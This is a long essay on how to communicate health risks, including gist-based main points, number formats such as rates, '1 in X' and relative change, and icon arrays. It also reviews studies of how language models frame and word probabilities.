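Reyna and colleagues summarise the best evidence on behaviour, which comes from a course for adolescents about sexual risk. The course taught both the low probability of catching HIV and the gist that "it only takes once". Teenagers who took it did better than a control group on 17 of 26 outcomes. On 9 outcomes, it also had larger effects than an existing successful course. The outcomes included intentions and risky behaviour, although the behaviour was self-reported.

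In 2016, Susan Blalock and Valerie Reyna reviewed 79 health studies that used the theory. They found that people who reasoned from gist usually made better judgements and decisions, but that several kinds of bias can impair such reasoning. Reyna worked on the theory, the tutor, the course and the review, so an independent trial would add more than another from the same group. The evidence is strongest for effects on knowledge and comprehension, and weakest for effects on behaviour. None of these trials tested putting a single sentence at the top of an answer, so the advice that follows is an inference from the theory.

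### Writing the sentence

A good main point gives the category of risk, what it means for this reader, and the reason.

The category should make clear which option the reader should take. Readers can learn what to do from "high enough to see a doctor today", but not from "small" or "serious". The right category also depends on what is at stake. Reyna and colleagues point out that nobody should regard a 25% chance of rain as the same level of risk as a 25% chance of breast cancer.

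The same figure can mean different things to different readers. Suppose a treatment reduces pain by 30%, from 7 to 4.9 on a ten-point scale. For a patient who can bear anything below 6, the treatment makes unbearable pain bearable. If the patient's limit is 4, the pain is still unbearable, and if it is 8, the pain was bearable already. "Reduces pain by 30%" is equally accurate in all three cases. A chatbot that knows what the pain stops someone from doing can say whether the treatment is likely to change that.

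Explaining why a number is high or low helps the reader remember that it is. Reyna and colleagues argue that calling a 20% risk of a heart attack high isn't enough, because patients who don't learn why are less likely to remember that it is high.

A writer can test a main point by asking whether a reader who remembered only that sentence would act rightly. A weak main point for the traveller would be "Calf pain after a long flight is usually just muscle strain, but in some cases it may indicate deep vein thrombosis, so it is important to monitor your symptoms." Every part of it is true, but most people would probably remember "usually a strain, keep an eye on it" and go to bed, including the reader with one swollen calf, who had a 15 in 100 chance of a clot in the earlier example.

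A better version is "See a doctor today if one calf is swollen or warm and the other isn't, because you may have a blood clot, which can kill you if it reaches your lungs." A second sentence can add that everyone else probably has a strain and can wait unless swelling appears.

The writer should also consider what happens if the reader remembers only half the sentence. The better version might shrink to "sore calf after a flight, see a doctor", which would send some people to a clinic needlessly. The weak one shrinks to "probably a strain", which would keep some people with clots at home. If a needless visit counts as one unit of harm and a missed clot as 50, a reader without swelling, whose risk is 1%, loses about half a unit on average by going. A reader with swelling loses almost seven by staying at home. The better version is therefore safer when half-remembered, unless readers without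 swelling outnumber those with it by more than about 14 to 1. In that case, the writer should make the swelling more memorable, perhaps by putting it first.

A writer can find out what gist a reader takes from a sentence by asking a crude question about it. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, a study of flu vaccination, asked people to rate the vaccine's overall risks as none, low, medium or high. If a test reader answers "none" when the right answer is "low, but act anyway", the sentence needs rewriting, even if the reader can repeat its figures.

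The figures should still follow closely after the main point. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (Broniatowski, 2019) advises intelligence analysts to give policy makers the bottom line alongside the precise details. The leaflet in *The effect of a supplementary ('gist-based') information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* does this within a phrase. It puts "98 out of 100" in brackets after "most people", so readers can see what "most" means and still remember the words if they forget the number.

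### When the reader already has a gist

Some readers already have a main point in mind, and a correct fact may not change it. Reyna and colleagues describe a survey of emergency-department patients about antibiotics, which don't work against viruses. Many of the patients knew something about the difference between viruses and bacteria, but 76% still agreed with the gist "why not take a risk?" They were already ill, so an antibiotic seemed to offer a chance of getting better with no downside.

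If a chatbot tells someone with a cold that "antibiotics do not treat viral infections," they can accept the fact and still want antibiotics because they think the doctor might be wrong about the virus. Reyna and colleagues suggest a gist that counters this reasoning directly: the patient would be trading a bad problem for the same problem or a worse one. The chatbot might say, "Don't take antibiotics for a cold, because they won't help you get over it and they can make you ill in other ways."

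This advice is harder to follow than it looks because the writer has to guess the gist the reader already holds. Someone who asks the same question because a relative has insisted on antibiotics may not hold the gist the writer expects. A chatbot can at least base its guess on the reader's own words.

### When a main point misleads

Everyday categories often have the wrong boundaries. Reyna and Brainerd, in *Numeracy, gist, literal thinking and the value of nothing in decision making*, give the example of blood alcohol. A rise from 0.06 to 0.08 is the same size as one from 0.04 to 0.06, but in many US jurisdictions the first makes a driver a criminal. Likewise, a fall in cancer risk from 1% to 0% feels different from a fall from 5% to 4%, because it turns a low risk into no risk.

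An action threshold creates the same kind of boundary, but everyday words for risk don't mark it. Most people would call both 1% and 4% low, yet with the 2% threshold from the calf example, a reader at 1% can wait and a reader at 4% should go. "The risk is low" would therefore mislead the reader at 4%. The students in LeClerc's road-salting game may have made a similar mistake, treating a 20% chance of freezing as low enough to leave the roads unsalted.

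The further the risk is above the threshold, the more a reader loses on average by wrongly staying at home. At a risk of 2.1%, the loss is only 0.07 units, so a writer needn't worry about cases that close. At 4% it is about one unit, and at 10%, which many people would still call low, it is about four. The writer should choose the category by comparing the risk with the threshold, and should say "low" only if the reader can safely act as though the risk were low.

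A main point can also hide a value judgement. Among 100 patients with a 4% risk of another clot, the invented blood thinner from the last section prevents about 3 clots and causes 2 serious bleeds. "The benefits outweigh the risks" is true for a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, but not for one who thinks it is twice as bad, since 2 bleeds then count as much as 4 clots. The second patient has no reason to suspect that the sentence depends on someone else's values, because it sounds like a medical finding.

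A writer can state a main point and still show the judgement behind it: "This drug prevents about 3 clots and causes about 2 serious bleeds in every 100 people like you, so it makes sense unless a bleed worries you much more than a clot." This version is longer, and some readers will remember only "it makes sense", but it gives them a chance to notice if they disagree.

### When the advice follows the user's wording

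A chatbot's main point can also depend on how the user phrases the question. Two patients with the same odds should get the same advice, even if one writes that an operation has a 60% chance of success and the other writes that it has a 40% chance of failure.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models advise people who are considering a risky action. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. They gave each scenario four versions, with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance that the action would turn out well, and worded each version three ways: neutrally, as a chance of success, and as a chance of failure. For each of the 2,880 prompts, the models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

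A user who mentions the chance of failure instead of the chance of success is more likely to get discouraging advice. The models' recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of comparisons. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%, and all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording, and another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain".

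Every model showed the effect, changing its recommendation in between 21.6% (Qwen3-VL-235B) and 63.3% (GPT-4o-mini) of comparisons. The rate was 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33.4% for GPT-5. Newer models may do better or worse. Random variation explains little of the effect. When the researchers repeatedly gave three of the models the same conversational wording, the recommendations disagreed only about 7% of the time. Three human raters who didn't know which wording had produced each reply also judged the replies to failure wordings to be more directive and to present more risk.

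The test may exaggerate the problem for real readers in two ways. Each model had to choose one of three labels, so a slight change of emphasis could tip it from "uncertain" to "no". Most scenarios also had no correct answer, because they didn't say how much the person stood to gain or lose. In those cases "uncertain" may have been the best reply, and the failure wording arguably pushed the models away from it. But users often leave out the same information, and a reader who gets a flat "no" won't know that another wording would have produced "uncertain".

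Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies on three of the models. Stating both probabilities (60% and 40%) in the prompt cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them cut the changes only to 22.8%. The researchers warn that a consistent model can still give bad advice.

A model can also keep the user's framing from affecting its answer by comparing the probability with the action threshold before it writes the main point. In the earlier debt example, a defendant should reply to the court if the chance of a good defence is above 5%. Someone who writes "I have a 90% chance of losing" has a 10% chance of winning, so the answer is to reply.

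It is less clear that the reader should see both versions. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* reports that people's choices in the disease problem still depend on the wording under those conditions. Reyna and colleagues object to giving patients both framings because patients must then reconcile two descriptions that seem to point in opposite directions. A chatbot can use both probabilities to reach its advice and then give the reader one clear statement.

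### Informing or steering

A writer who chooses the gist has some power over the decision. Reyna and colleagues don't consider this persuasion, because they think patients already have values, such as wanting to stay alive or to spare their family hardship, and a good gist helps them see which of those values the decision involves. They place gist between a "sterile" list of facts and an attempt to change what the patient wants. They think the expert should say what the facts mean for most people most of the time, note the major exceptions, explain the reasoning and make the details easy to find. They believe this avoids overwhelming patients with information without asking them to obey blindly.

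Supporters of this view also argue that a balanced layout can mislead. One decision aid on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine gives parents nine pages of facts, with lists of advantages and disadvantages. It lists protection from encephalitis and death as advantages, and a 1 in 1 million chance of a serious complication, such as a severe allergic reaction, as a disadvantage, along with the guilt a parent might feel if it happened. A parent could read every page and conclude that the two sides are about even.

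Michael Blastland, David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues argued instead in *Nature* in 2020 that people who communicate evidence should aim to inform, not persuade, and should disclose the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. An expert who starts from the decision they want readers to make can easily leave out whatever complicates it, and readers who discover the omission may stop trusting the expert.

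Blastland and colleagues also warned against false balance, so they have no reason to defend giving a one-in-a-million harm as much space as protection from death. The two sides differ mainly over how much the expert should interpret for the reader. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* cites an experiment in which charts of a new medicine's risks and benefits did most to make patients likely to take it when the charts included an explanation of the gist, especially among patients with low numeracy. Supporters of gist can say that the explanation helped these patients understand the medicine, and critics can say that it merely persuaded them to take it. To decide between them, a researcher would need to know which patients should have taken the medicine.

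Withholding interpretation doesn't make an answer neutral. In the experiment by Blalock and colleagues, leaving out the numbers moved people towards the medicine or away from it. LeClerc's students had the numbers without any interpretation and often chose badly. Any wording will push some readers, so the writer may as well push them openly towards what the evidence supports.

A chatbot has more reason for restraint than a doctor. A doctor who misjudges what a patient cares about may see it in the patient's face, and the mistake affects one person. A chatbot may give the same slanted sentence to everyone who asks, and most of them won't check it. One safeguard is to ask whether a reader who would choose differently could still accept the main point as accurate. A parent who refuses the measles vaccine on religious grounds can still accept that measles is far more dangerous than the vaccine,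 but the claim that the blood thinner's benefits outweigh its risks fails this test because a patient who dreads bleeding can't accept it.

Including the reason in the sentence also helps here, because it gives the reader something to disagree with. If the answer says only "Take the drug", that patient can only obey or refuse. Adding "because it prevents more clots than it causes bleeds" lets the patient reply that a bleed is worse than a clot.

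## Putting probabilities into numbers and words

A patient who reads only that a drug prevents more clots than it causes bleeds can't tell whether the difference is one person in ten or one in ten thousand. The figures after the main point have to show the size of that difference. A writer can describe the same risk as "rare", 0.1%, 1 in 1,000 or a 99.9% chance of escaping harm. Readers respond differently to these descriptions, even when all four are accurate.

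### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

The largest body of evidence on these choices is the Making Numbers Meaningful review, a series of papers that Jessica Ancker of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Brian Zikmund-Fisher of the University of Michigan and five colleagues published in 2025. The team searched seven databases and four journals for studies published up to 2020 that gave patients or other lay people the same health figures in at least two formats. They found 316 articles on probabilities.

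These studies compared different formats and measured different things, so the team broke each study into separate findings. In *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) give the example of a study that compares percentages, icon arrays and bar charts, and measures how well people recall the numbers, spot the best treatment and choose one. That study yields nine findings, one for each pair of formats on each measure. Reviewers scored every finding's credibility out of 10, then graded groups of similar findings. They called evidence strong only if at least two credible findings agreed, and insufficient if findings were too few or disagreed. There can also be strong evidence that a format makes no difference.

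The team treated reading one probability, such as the chance of a side effect, and comparing two, such as the chance of a stroke with and without a pill, as separate tasks. A format can suit one task and not the other. "1 in 250" is clear enough alone, but a reader comparing it with "1 in 100" has to remember that the bigger second number means the smaller risk. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for every purpose.

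The review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), includes 282 findings on how large or worrying a probability seemed, but only 67 on intentions or behaviour, most of them self-reported. These 67 mostly show whether a format made people more willing to act, not whether they should have acted. With the 2% threshold from the calf example, a format that increases worry helps a reader whose risk is 4% but harms one whose risk is 1%.

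### Number or word

Drug labels in Europe are a good test of how readers understand probability words, because the words have official meanings. Under the European Commission's recommended terms, a "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, and a "rare" one affects no more than 1 in 1,000. Ancker and colleagues report that, across 12 high-credibility findings, people who saw the official word generally thought the side effect was more likely, or worried about it more, than people who saw the matching number.

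In 8 of 10 findings, the words also had a stronger influence than numbers on what people planned to do, so someone may refuse a drug with a "rare" side effect but accept one whose side effect occurs in 0.1% of patients. The review's table rates this evidence as strong, but its abstract doesn't include it in the list of formats that influence intentions. Several studies used the European terms for small risks, so the result may not hold for words such as "likely". With other words, the direction of the effect varied. In one study, words made low probabilities seem higher than numbers did and high probabilities seem lower.

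A writer can also give both words and numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people probabilities as words, as numbers or as words with numbers. They checked the answers against a scheme that fixes the range each word covers. People who saw numbers, with or without words, agreed with the scheme more and better distinguished low probabilities from high ones. Most people also seem to like numbers. In 8 of the 13 findings on preference that Ancker and colleagues considered credible enough to use, people preferred numbers, or numbers with words, to words alone.

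In one high-credibility finding, people thought a side effect was more likely when a word accompanied the number. A frequency word such as "rare" therefore adds little to "1 in 1,000" and may distort it. It is more useful to add a phrase that compares the risk with the threshold for action, such as "high enough to see a doctor today", because readers can't get that from the number.

### How language models use risk words

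In a study in *JAMA Network Open*, Nicholas Jackson, Katerina Andreadis and Jessica Ancker tested what probabilities models assign to these words. According to Vanderbilt Health, they put patients' questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2.0, Gemini 2.0 and ChatGPT-4o. The models' numbers were, on average, far above the European limits.

| Term | European drug labels | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
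| Rare | up to 0.1% | up to 4% |
| Uncommon | up to 1% | up to 12% |
| Common | up to 10% | up to 36% |

The gap grows as the risk shrinks, from less than fourfold for "common" to twelvefold for "uncommon" and fortyfold for "rare". Suppose a reader who would stop taking a drug at a 2% risk sees "rare" on a European leaflet and asks a chatbot what it means. The true risk is at most 0.1%, but if the chatbot says it could be 4%, the reader has a reason to stop taking the drug.

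The models often gave no number, especially when the question sounded anxious or the medical problem was severe. The evidence on European terms suggests that a word alone frightens people more than a figure does, which weakens the defence a developer might make that leaving out the figure is tactful towards someone already worried. The results varied widely between the four models, which are all old now. A model that defines "rare" badly when asked may also still use it sensibly in an answer.

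A newer study, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), tested whether models can at least keep such words in the right order. The researchers made up 100 predictions, with likelihoods from 5% to 95% and different amounts of uncertainty, and drew 100 sample probabilities from each. They gave the samples to nine models, including GPT-5.4, as the output of an imaginary prediction system. For each prediction, the model chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty. The researchers set the task in six contexts, including cancer, floods and restaurant recommendations, and repeated each prompt ten times at each of ten temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

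Each model received two scores from 0 to 1, one for consistency and one for calibration. Consistency was how often the model chose the same phrase for the same input. Calibration was how well stronger phrases went with higher numbers, although the term usually refers to how well stated likelihoods match how often things happen. A model lost marks if it called a 35% chance "likely" and a 65% chance "unlikely", or if it never used some of the phrases.

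The models were generally consistent but poorly calibrated, and they did much worse with phrases for uncertainty than with phrases for likelihood. Changing the context could alter both scores. The researchers then gave the models the likelihood and a measure of certainty directly, so they didn't have to work these out from the samples. This made the context matter less but did not fix the calibration, which suggests that the models have trouble choosing the words. Consistency then does little to help readers, since someone who asks twice and gets the same wrong word will probably trust it more.

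Six of the nine models were small open ones, so the overall result is weak evidence about the large models behind popular chatbots. The test also had no likelihood below 5%, so it left out nearly everything described as rare or uncommon on a drug label. Because the calibration score depends on order, a model could score well even if it used every phrase for numbers that are too low.

The simplest fix is to have the model print the number, but models may drop numbers when they simplify. Ahamed, Ash and Matthews, in *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, asked ChatGPT-4 to explain the risks of six medical procedures to an average patient in easy language. When they uploaded a scientific paper, the model removed every percentage. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients and fatigue in 90%, but the model wrote that patients "may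 feel very tired or weak". A patient could easily take "may" to mean that most people don't have these side effects.

The researchers also uploaded the paper together with an article for patients. With the same prompt, the model used nothing from the paper. When the prompt named both files and allowed the model to include useful details from the paper, 94% of the items the researchers were looking for appeared. GPT-5 gave consistent results.

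The 94% measures how much material reached the summary, not whether patients understood it. One item was the idea that fasting reduces the side effects of chemotherapy, which a cautious doctor might prefer to leave out. The successful prompt also differed from the other in several ways, so it isn't clear which part worked. But the result shows that these models could keep the numbers in a plain-language summary when prompted to.

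### Percentage or frequency

For a single risk, 5% and 5 in 100 work about equally well. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence that people see the two as equally likely as strong, but the evidence on which is easier to remember conflicts. In LeClerc's road-salting game, which had a right answer, students also did about as well with a number of days out of 100 as with a percentage.

*Evidence-based risk communication* (2014), a systematic review of 91 studies, also reached no conclusion about frequencies and percentages. Its example of a frequency was "1 in 5". The 2025 review treats "1 in 5" and "20 in 100" as different formats. Readers respond to them differently, so combining them could hide a real effect.

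Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that people calculate the difference between two risks more accurately from rates such as 25 in 100 and 5 in 100 than from percentages or "1 in X". They add that it is better not to make readers calculate at all. An AI answer can state the difference, which removes most of the advantage of using rates.

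A vague denominator causes more trouble than the choice of format. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write decision aids, criticises "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it leaves out whose chance it is. It suggests "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" instead, and accepts the same sentence with a percentage. Stating the period matters as much as stating the group. In one study, people thought a risk was much higher when they saw it over a lifetime instead of ten years, which is reasonable because the lifetime figure was larger. The period should fit the reader's decision, so someone deciding whether to see a doctor tonight needs to know the risk of waiting until morning.

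### Which denominator

"1 in 20" seems larger than "5 in 100" or "5%" to many people. Ancker and colleagues report 16 findings that the "1 in X" format has this effect and 6 that it has no effect, and they grade the evidence as strong. The format influenced intentions in two of three findings.

The "1 in X" format can also change real choices. Pighin et al. (2023) offered people a choice between losing some money for certain and a lottery in which they might lose all of it. Fewer people chose the lottery when the chance of losing was in the "1 in X" format, even in a version where the lottery was the better bet on average. The effect disappeared when the options differed more in average value. If medical decisions work the same way, the format matters mainly when the risk is close to the action threshold, where a wrong choice does the reader the least harm.

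Using "1 in X" to get readers to act would push people who should wait as well as people who should act, and weak evidence suggests it makes risks harder to rank. Some older advice contradicts the 2025 finding. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a review of advice and evidence, cites a 2007 paper for the claim that a ratio in small numbers, such as 1 in 10, makes an event seem less likely than the same ratio in larger numbers. The 2025 review is the better guide because it draws on far more comparisons.

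It is safer to give risks as rates out of 100, 1,000 or 10,000, with the same denominator for every risk in the answer. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found that people calculate better when denominators match. If one side effect occurs in 5 of 100 people and another in 2 of 1,000, the answer should give them as 50 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000.

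Whole numbers also help. In a large study that the review includes, people remembered percentages best with no decimal places and trusted them most with none or one. If a model reports a risk as 9.966% rather than 10%, readers are more likely to forget the figure and no more likely to trust it.

### Absolute or relative change

Suppose that 2 in 1,000 people have a stroke in a year, and that among people who take a certain migraine drug the figure is 3 in 1,000. A writer could describe the change in all of these ways:

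| Format | Wording |
|---|---|
| Relative change | 50% higher |
| Absolute change | one more person in 1,000 |
| Two risks | 2 in 1,000 without the drug, 3 in 1,000 with it |
| "1 in X" | up from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 333 |
| Chance of avoiding a stroke | down from 99.8% to 99.7% |
| Number who take the drug for each extra stroke | 1,000 |
| European term | "uncommon" with or without the drug |

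"50% higher" is the wording most likely to make people stop taking the drug, but it doesn't help them decide whether they should. The risk rises from 2 to 3 in 1,000, so if 1,000 people stopped taking the drug for a year, one of them would avoid a stroke. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if a stroke is more than 1,000 times as bad as a year without the drug. A rise from 200 to 300 in 1,000 would also be 50%, but stopping would then be worthwhile if a stroke were more than 10 times as bad.

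People are more inclined to act when they see a relative change in risk, alone or with other figures, than when they see the two risks or the absolute difference. This held in 14 of 17 findings in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025). For example, more people will choose a treatment described as "halving" their risk than one described as cutting it from 10% to 5%. The 2014 review found that people understood the figures more accurately when formats included absolute changes, and that these formats seemed less likely to influence them towards accepting treatment.

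Even doctors may be swayed by how a benefit is worded. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* describes a survey in which family doctors imagined being a patient at risk of dying from heart disease. Of those who read that a medicine would reduce the risk by 50%, 68% would take it. Only 18% would take it among those who read the equivalent statement that it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The second wording changed both from risk to survival and from a relative to an absolute figure, so the survey can't show how much each change contributed.

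The number needed to treat is the number of people who must take a treatment for one of them to benefit. If a drug cuts a risk from 10% to 5%, the number is 20. Doctors find it convenient, but it works badly for lay readers. The 2014 review found that it reduced understanding, and in six of seven findings in the 2025 review, it prompted action less effectively than most other formats. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence* describes a study in which 80% of participants agreed with the benefit of a medicine whatever the number was, so they apparently weren't using it.

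There is weak evidence that people are better at picking the more effective of two treatments when they see relative risk reductions. A writer may also need a relative figure to calculate how a drug would change the reader's risk, which may differ from that of the people in the trial. If a trial reports that a drug halves a risk, the reader's risk is 4%, and halving is a fair estimate for people like them, the answer should say that the drug would lower their risk to about 2%.

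How absolute risks are presented also affects how people react to them. There is moderate evidence that people worry less when told that a risk of 10 in 100 rises by 3 in 100 than when given the two risks, 10 in 100 and 13 in 100. A company could use this to play down a side effect. Giving both risks and then the difference seems fairest: "In a year, about 2 in 1,000 people like you have a stroke without this drug and about 3 in 1,000 have one with it, so it causes about one extra stroke." This gives readers all the figures they need to decide, though no study in the review shows that this exact wording leads to better decisions.

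### Counting successes or failures

Wording a figure as a gain or a loss also changes how people react to it. Ancker and colleagues report that in all 11 findings on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working, people thought success more likely when they read the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. The evidence for bad outcomes is less consistent, with an effect in four of eight findings. They grade the effect on intentions as strong for both benefits and harms. Their review has only one finding on behaviour, which is self-reported and too little to support a conclusion.

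An answer becomes slanted if its figures for benefit and harm are both worded to favour the treatment, or both worded to count against it. "70 in 100 people get better, and 90 in 100 have no side effects" makes a treatment sound excellent. A writer can instead count the people to whom something happens, as in "70 in 100 get better, and 10 in 100 have side effects." The wording of the benefit then favours the treatment and the wording of the harm counts against it. Nobody has shown that the two effects cancel out, but this is better than slanting both figures the same way.

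For a reader choosing between two treatments for a serious illness, death rates may be clearer than survival rates. In one high-credibility finding, people were better at picking the better option when shown the percentage who died than when shown the percentage who survived. The difference between 10 and 20 deaths is probably easier to see than the difference between 90 and 80 survivors.

### What to compare the risk with

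Readers need to see an option compared with the alternative, such as not taking the drug or waiting until tomorrow. Writers often compare the reader's risk with the average person's instead. This comparison had no effect on intentions in three findings, and it changed how people saw the risk in only 7 of 15. When it does have an effect, it may mislead people. In one study that Benda and colleagues include, people rated a drug's effectiveness as more important when told their risk was above average than when told it was below, although the risk itself was the same. If acting is worthwhile above a 2% risk, a reader with a 5% risk should act whether the average is 3% or 8%.

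Comparisons with unrelated dangers, such as car accidents, seem to make little difference to how likely or worrying a risk appears, so they mostly add length. Anecdotes have more influence. One about someone who got headaches from a drug makes headaches seem more likely, and there is moderate evidence that anecdotes change people's intentions. If a chatbot quotes a patient's forum post beside a trial result, the post may undo the effect of the trial's figure.

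Labels such as "normal" and "positive" make people react more strongly to a test result, whether they reassure or alarm. This is useful only if the label's boundary is where the reader should act, as with a mark showing where many doctors become concerned.

### Rules for writers and models

A writer can follow these rules directly, and a company can put them in its model's instructions.

1. Give a number whenever the decision depends on how likely something is. The evidence that words mislead is strong for the European side-effect terms and less certain for others.
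2. When a source uses a defined word, convert it with the source's own definition. "Rare" on a European drug label means up to 1 in 1,000, and the models that Vanderbilt Health describes would have got this wrong by a wide margin.
3. Use whole numbers out of 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and keep the denominator the same. Ancker and colleagues found good evidence that matching denominators help with calculation, but the advice on decimals depends mainly on one large study.
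4. Avoid "1 in X", except for "1 in 100" and the like where every other risk has the same denominator. The evidence that the format inflates risks is strong, though the evidence that it changes decisions is thinner.
5. Name the group and the period. This is the primer's advice and common sense more than an experimental result.
6. For a change, give both risks and the difference. Leave out the relative change unless the reader has already met it in a headline, in which case the answer should explain it. The 2014 and 2025 reviews agree that relative figures are more persuasive.
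7. Count the people who benefit and the people who are harmed, out of the same total. The effect of framing on intentions is well established, but this remedy is an inference from it.
8. Tell the model which source holds the figures and ask it to keep them, then check that they survived. Ahamed and colleagues tested permission to use details, not a direct order to keep numbers, so a stricter instruction might do better still.

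## Drawing the risk as an icon array

Even when two rates share a denominator, the reader has to imagine the hundred people they describe. An icon array shows those people as a grid of symbols, one per person, with a different symbol or colour for those affected. These arrays represent risks of 3 in 100 and 5 in 100, with black circles for the people affected.

```
3 in 100                 5 in 100

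● ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○      ● ● ● ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○      ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○      ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○      ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○      ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○      ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○      ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○      ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○      ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
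○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○      ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

An icon array shows that the second risk is larger and that most people in both groups are unaffected. The sentence "Five people had the side effect, up from three" conveys only the increase.

### Why it helps to show the whole group

People often notice how many are affected and overlook the size of the group, a habit psychologists call denominator neglect. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes an experiment in which people thought a cancer that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people was more likely than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first.

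An icon array shows the whole group, which should make it harder to overlook. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic tested this on national samples of 513 people in the United States and 534 in Germany. Participants read about an invented cholesterol drug that halved the risk of dying from a heart attack. In one version, 80 of 800 patients died without the drug and 5 of 100 died with it. A reader who compares only the 80 and the 5 will think the drug prevents almost all of these deaths.

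Half the participants also saw two arrays with one circle per patient. Everyone then estimated how many of 1,000 patients would die with and without the drug, and an answer counted as correct only if the two estimates implied a reduction of exactly 50%. When the two groups of patients differed in size, the arrays cut the share of wrong answers from 74% to 42% among people with low numeracy and from 26% to 15% among people with high numeracy.

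A writer can avoid much of this problem by giving both risks out of the same number. With equal groups and no arrays, 6% of the more numerate participants were wrong, compared with 56% of the less numerate ones. Arrays may therefore help less numerate readers in ways that matching denominators doesn't. The test also partly measured arithmetic, which an AI answer can do for the reader.

In a study of 96 Polish immigrants to the United Kingdom, icon arrays improved accuracy more when the text was in English than in Polish. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues suggest that participants reading English ignored the words and relied on the picture. The same could happen when someone asks a chatbot a question in their second language.

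Reading an icon array takes graph literacy, the ability to understand charts. Benda and colleagues report that graphics may improve calculation most, or even only, among people with high graph literacy. Someone who struggles with both numbers and charts may gain little.

### Choosing the design

The most important choice is whether to draw the whole group or only the people affected. If the arrays above had no white circles, the reader would see a row of three beside a row of five, and the second risk would look much larger. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that a difference between two risks seems bigger when a graphic leaves out the unaffected people, and that people are then more inclined to act on it. In six findings, people were willing to pay more for a safer product when they saw only the affected icons than when they saw the rates. Much like a relative risk, a row of affected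 people persuades readers without showing how common the problem is. There is weak evidence that it also makes the numbers harder to remember.

Grouping the affected icons makes an array easier to read. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that people are better at picking the larger of two risks from grouped icons than from scattered ones. Scattering can reasonably be used to show that nobody knows who will be affected, but it can distort the risk. *Probability overestimation induced by icon arrays* reports two studies, with 1,171 participants in total, in which people overestimated probabilities when the icons were scattered and the outcome was severe. A sentence can explain instead that chance decides who is affected.

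Human figures are easier to remember than blocks, according to two high-credibility findings in the review by Ancker and colleagues. They may also make a risk seem larger. *Investigating Perceptual Biases in Icon Arrays* (2022) cites earlier research linking more realistic icons to higher perceived risk. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, an online randomised survey, participants liked an array of 100 people best and read it correctly most often. An array of 100 circles came next, along with words. Circles are a sensible default for a text answer because they line up more reliably than emoji.

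One hundred icons are enough when both risks are whole numbers out of 100. In the earlier migraine example, the risks of a stroke were 2 and 3 in 1,000, so an array of 100 would have to shade a fifth of an icon for the lower risk. An array of 1,000 could show both risks, but the reader would have to find one extra icon among a thousand. The phrase "one extra stroke per 1,000 people" is quicker to read. In one study, people worried less about rarer side effects when the figures were out of 100 instead of 1,000, with or without arrays, but another study found no difference.

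To compare two options, a writer can draw two arrays or use one array with a third symbol for the extra people affected. Suppose a drug raises the risk of nausea from 10 in 100 to 13 in 100. A single array would show 10 people who would feel sick anyway, 3 more who feel sick because of the drug, and 87 who feel fine. As with numbers alone, people worry less about side effects when they see this version than when they see two separate arrays, though Benda and colleagues rate the evidence as only moderate. The single array shows the drug's own effect more clearly, while two arrays are better for showing each total. A writer can convey both by drawing two arrays with the same number of icons in the same layout and adding a sentence that gives the difference.

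Either design needs the numbers beside it. People prefer labelled graphics, and a reader who has to count circles may get the count wrong.

### What arrays change, task by task

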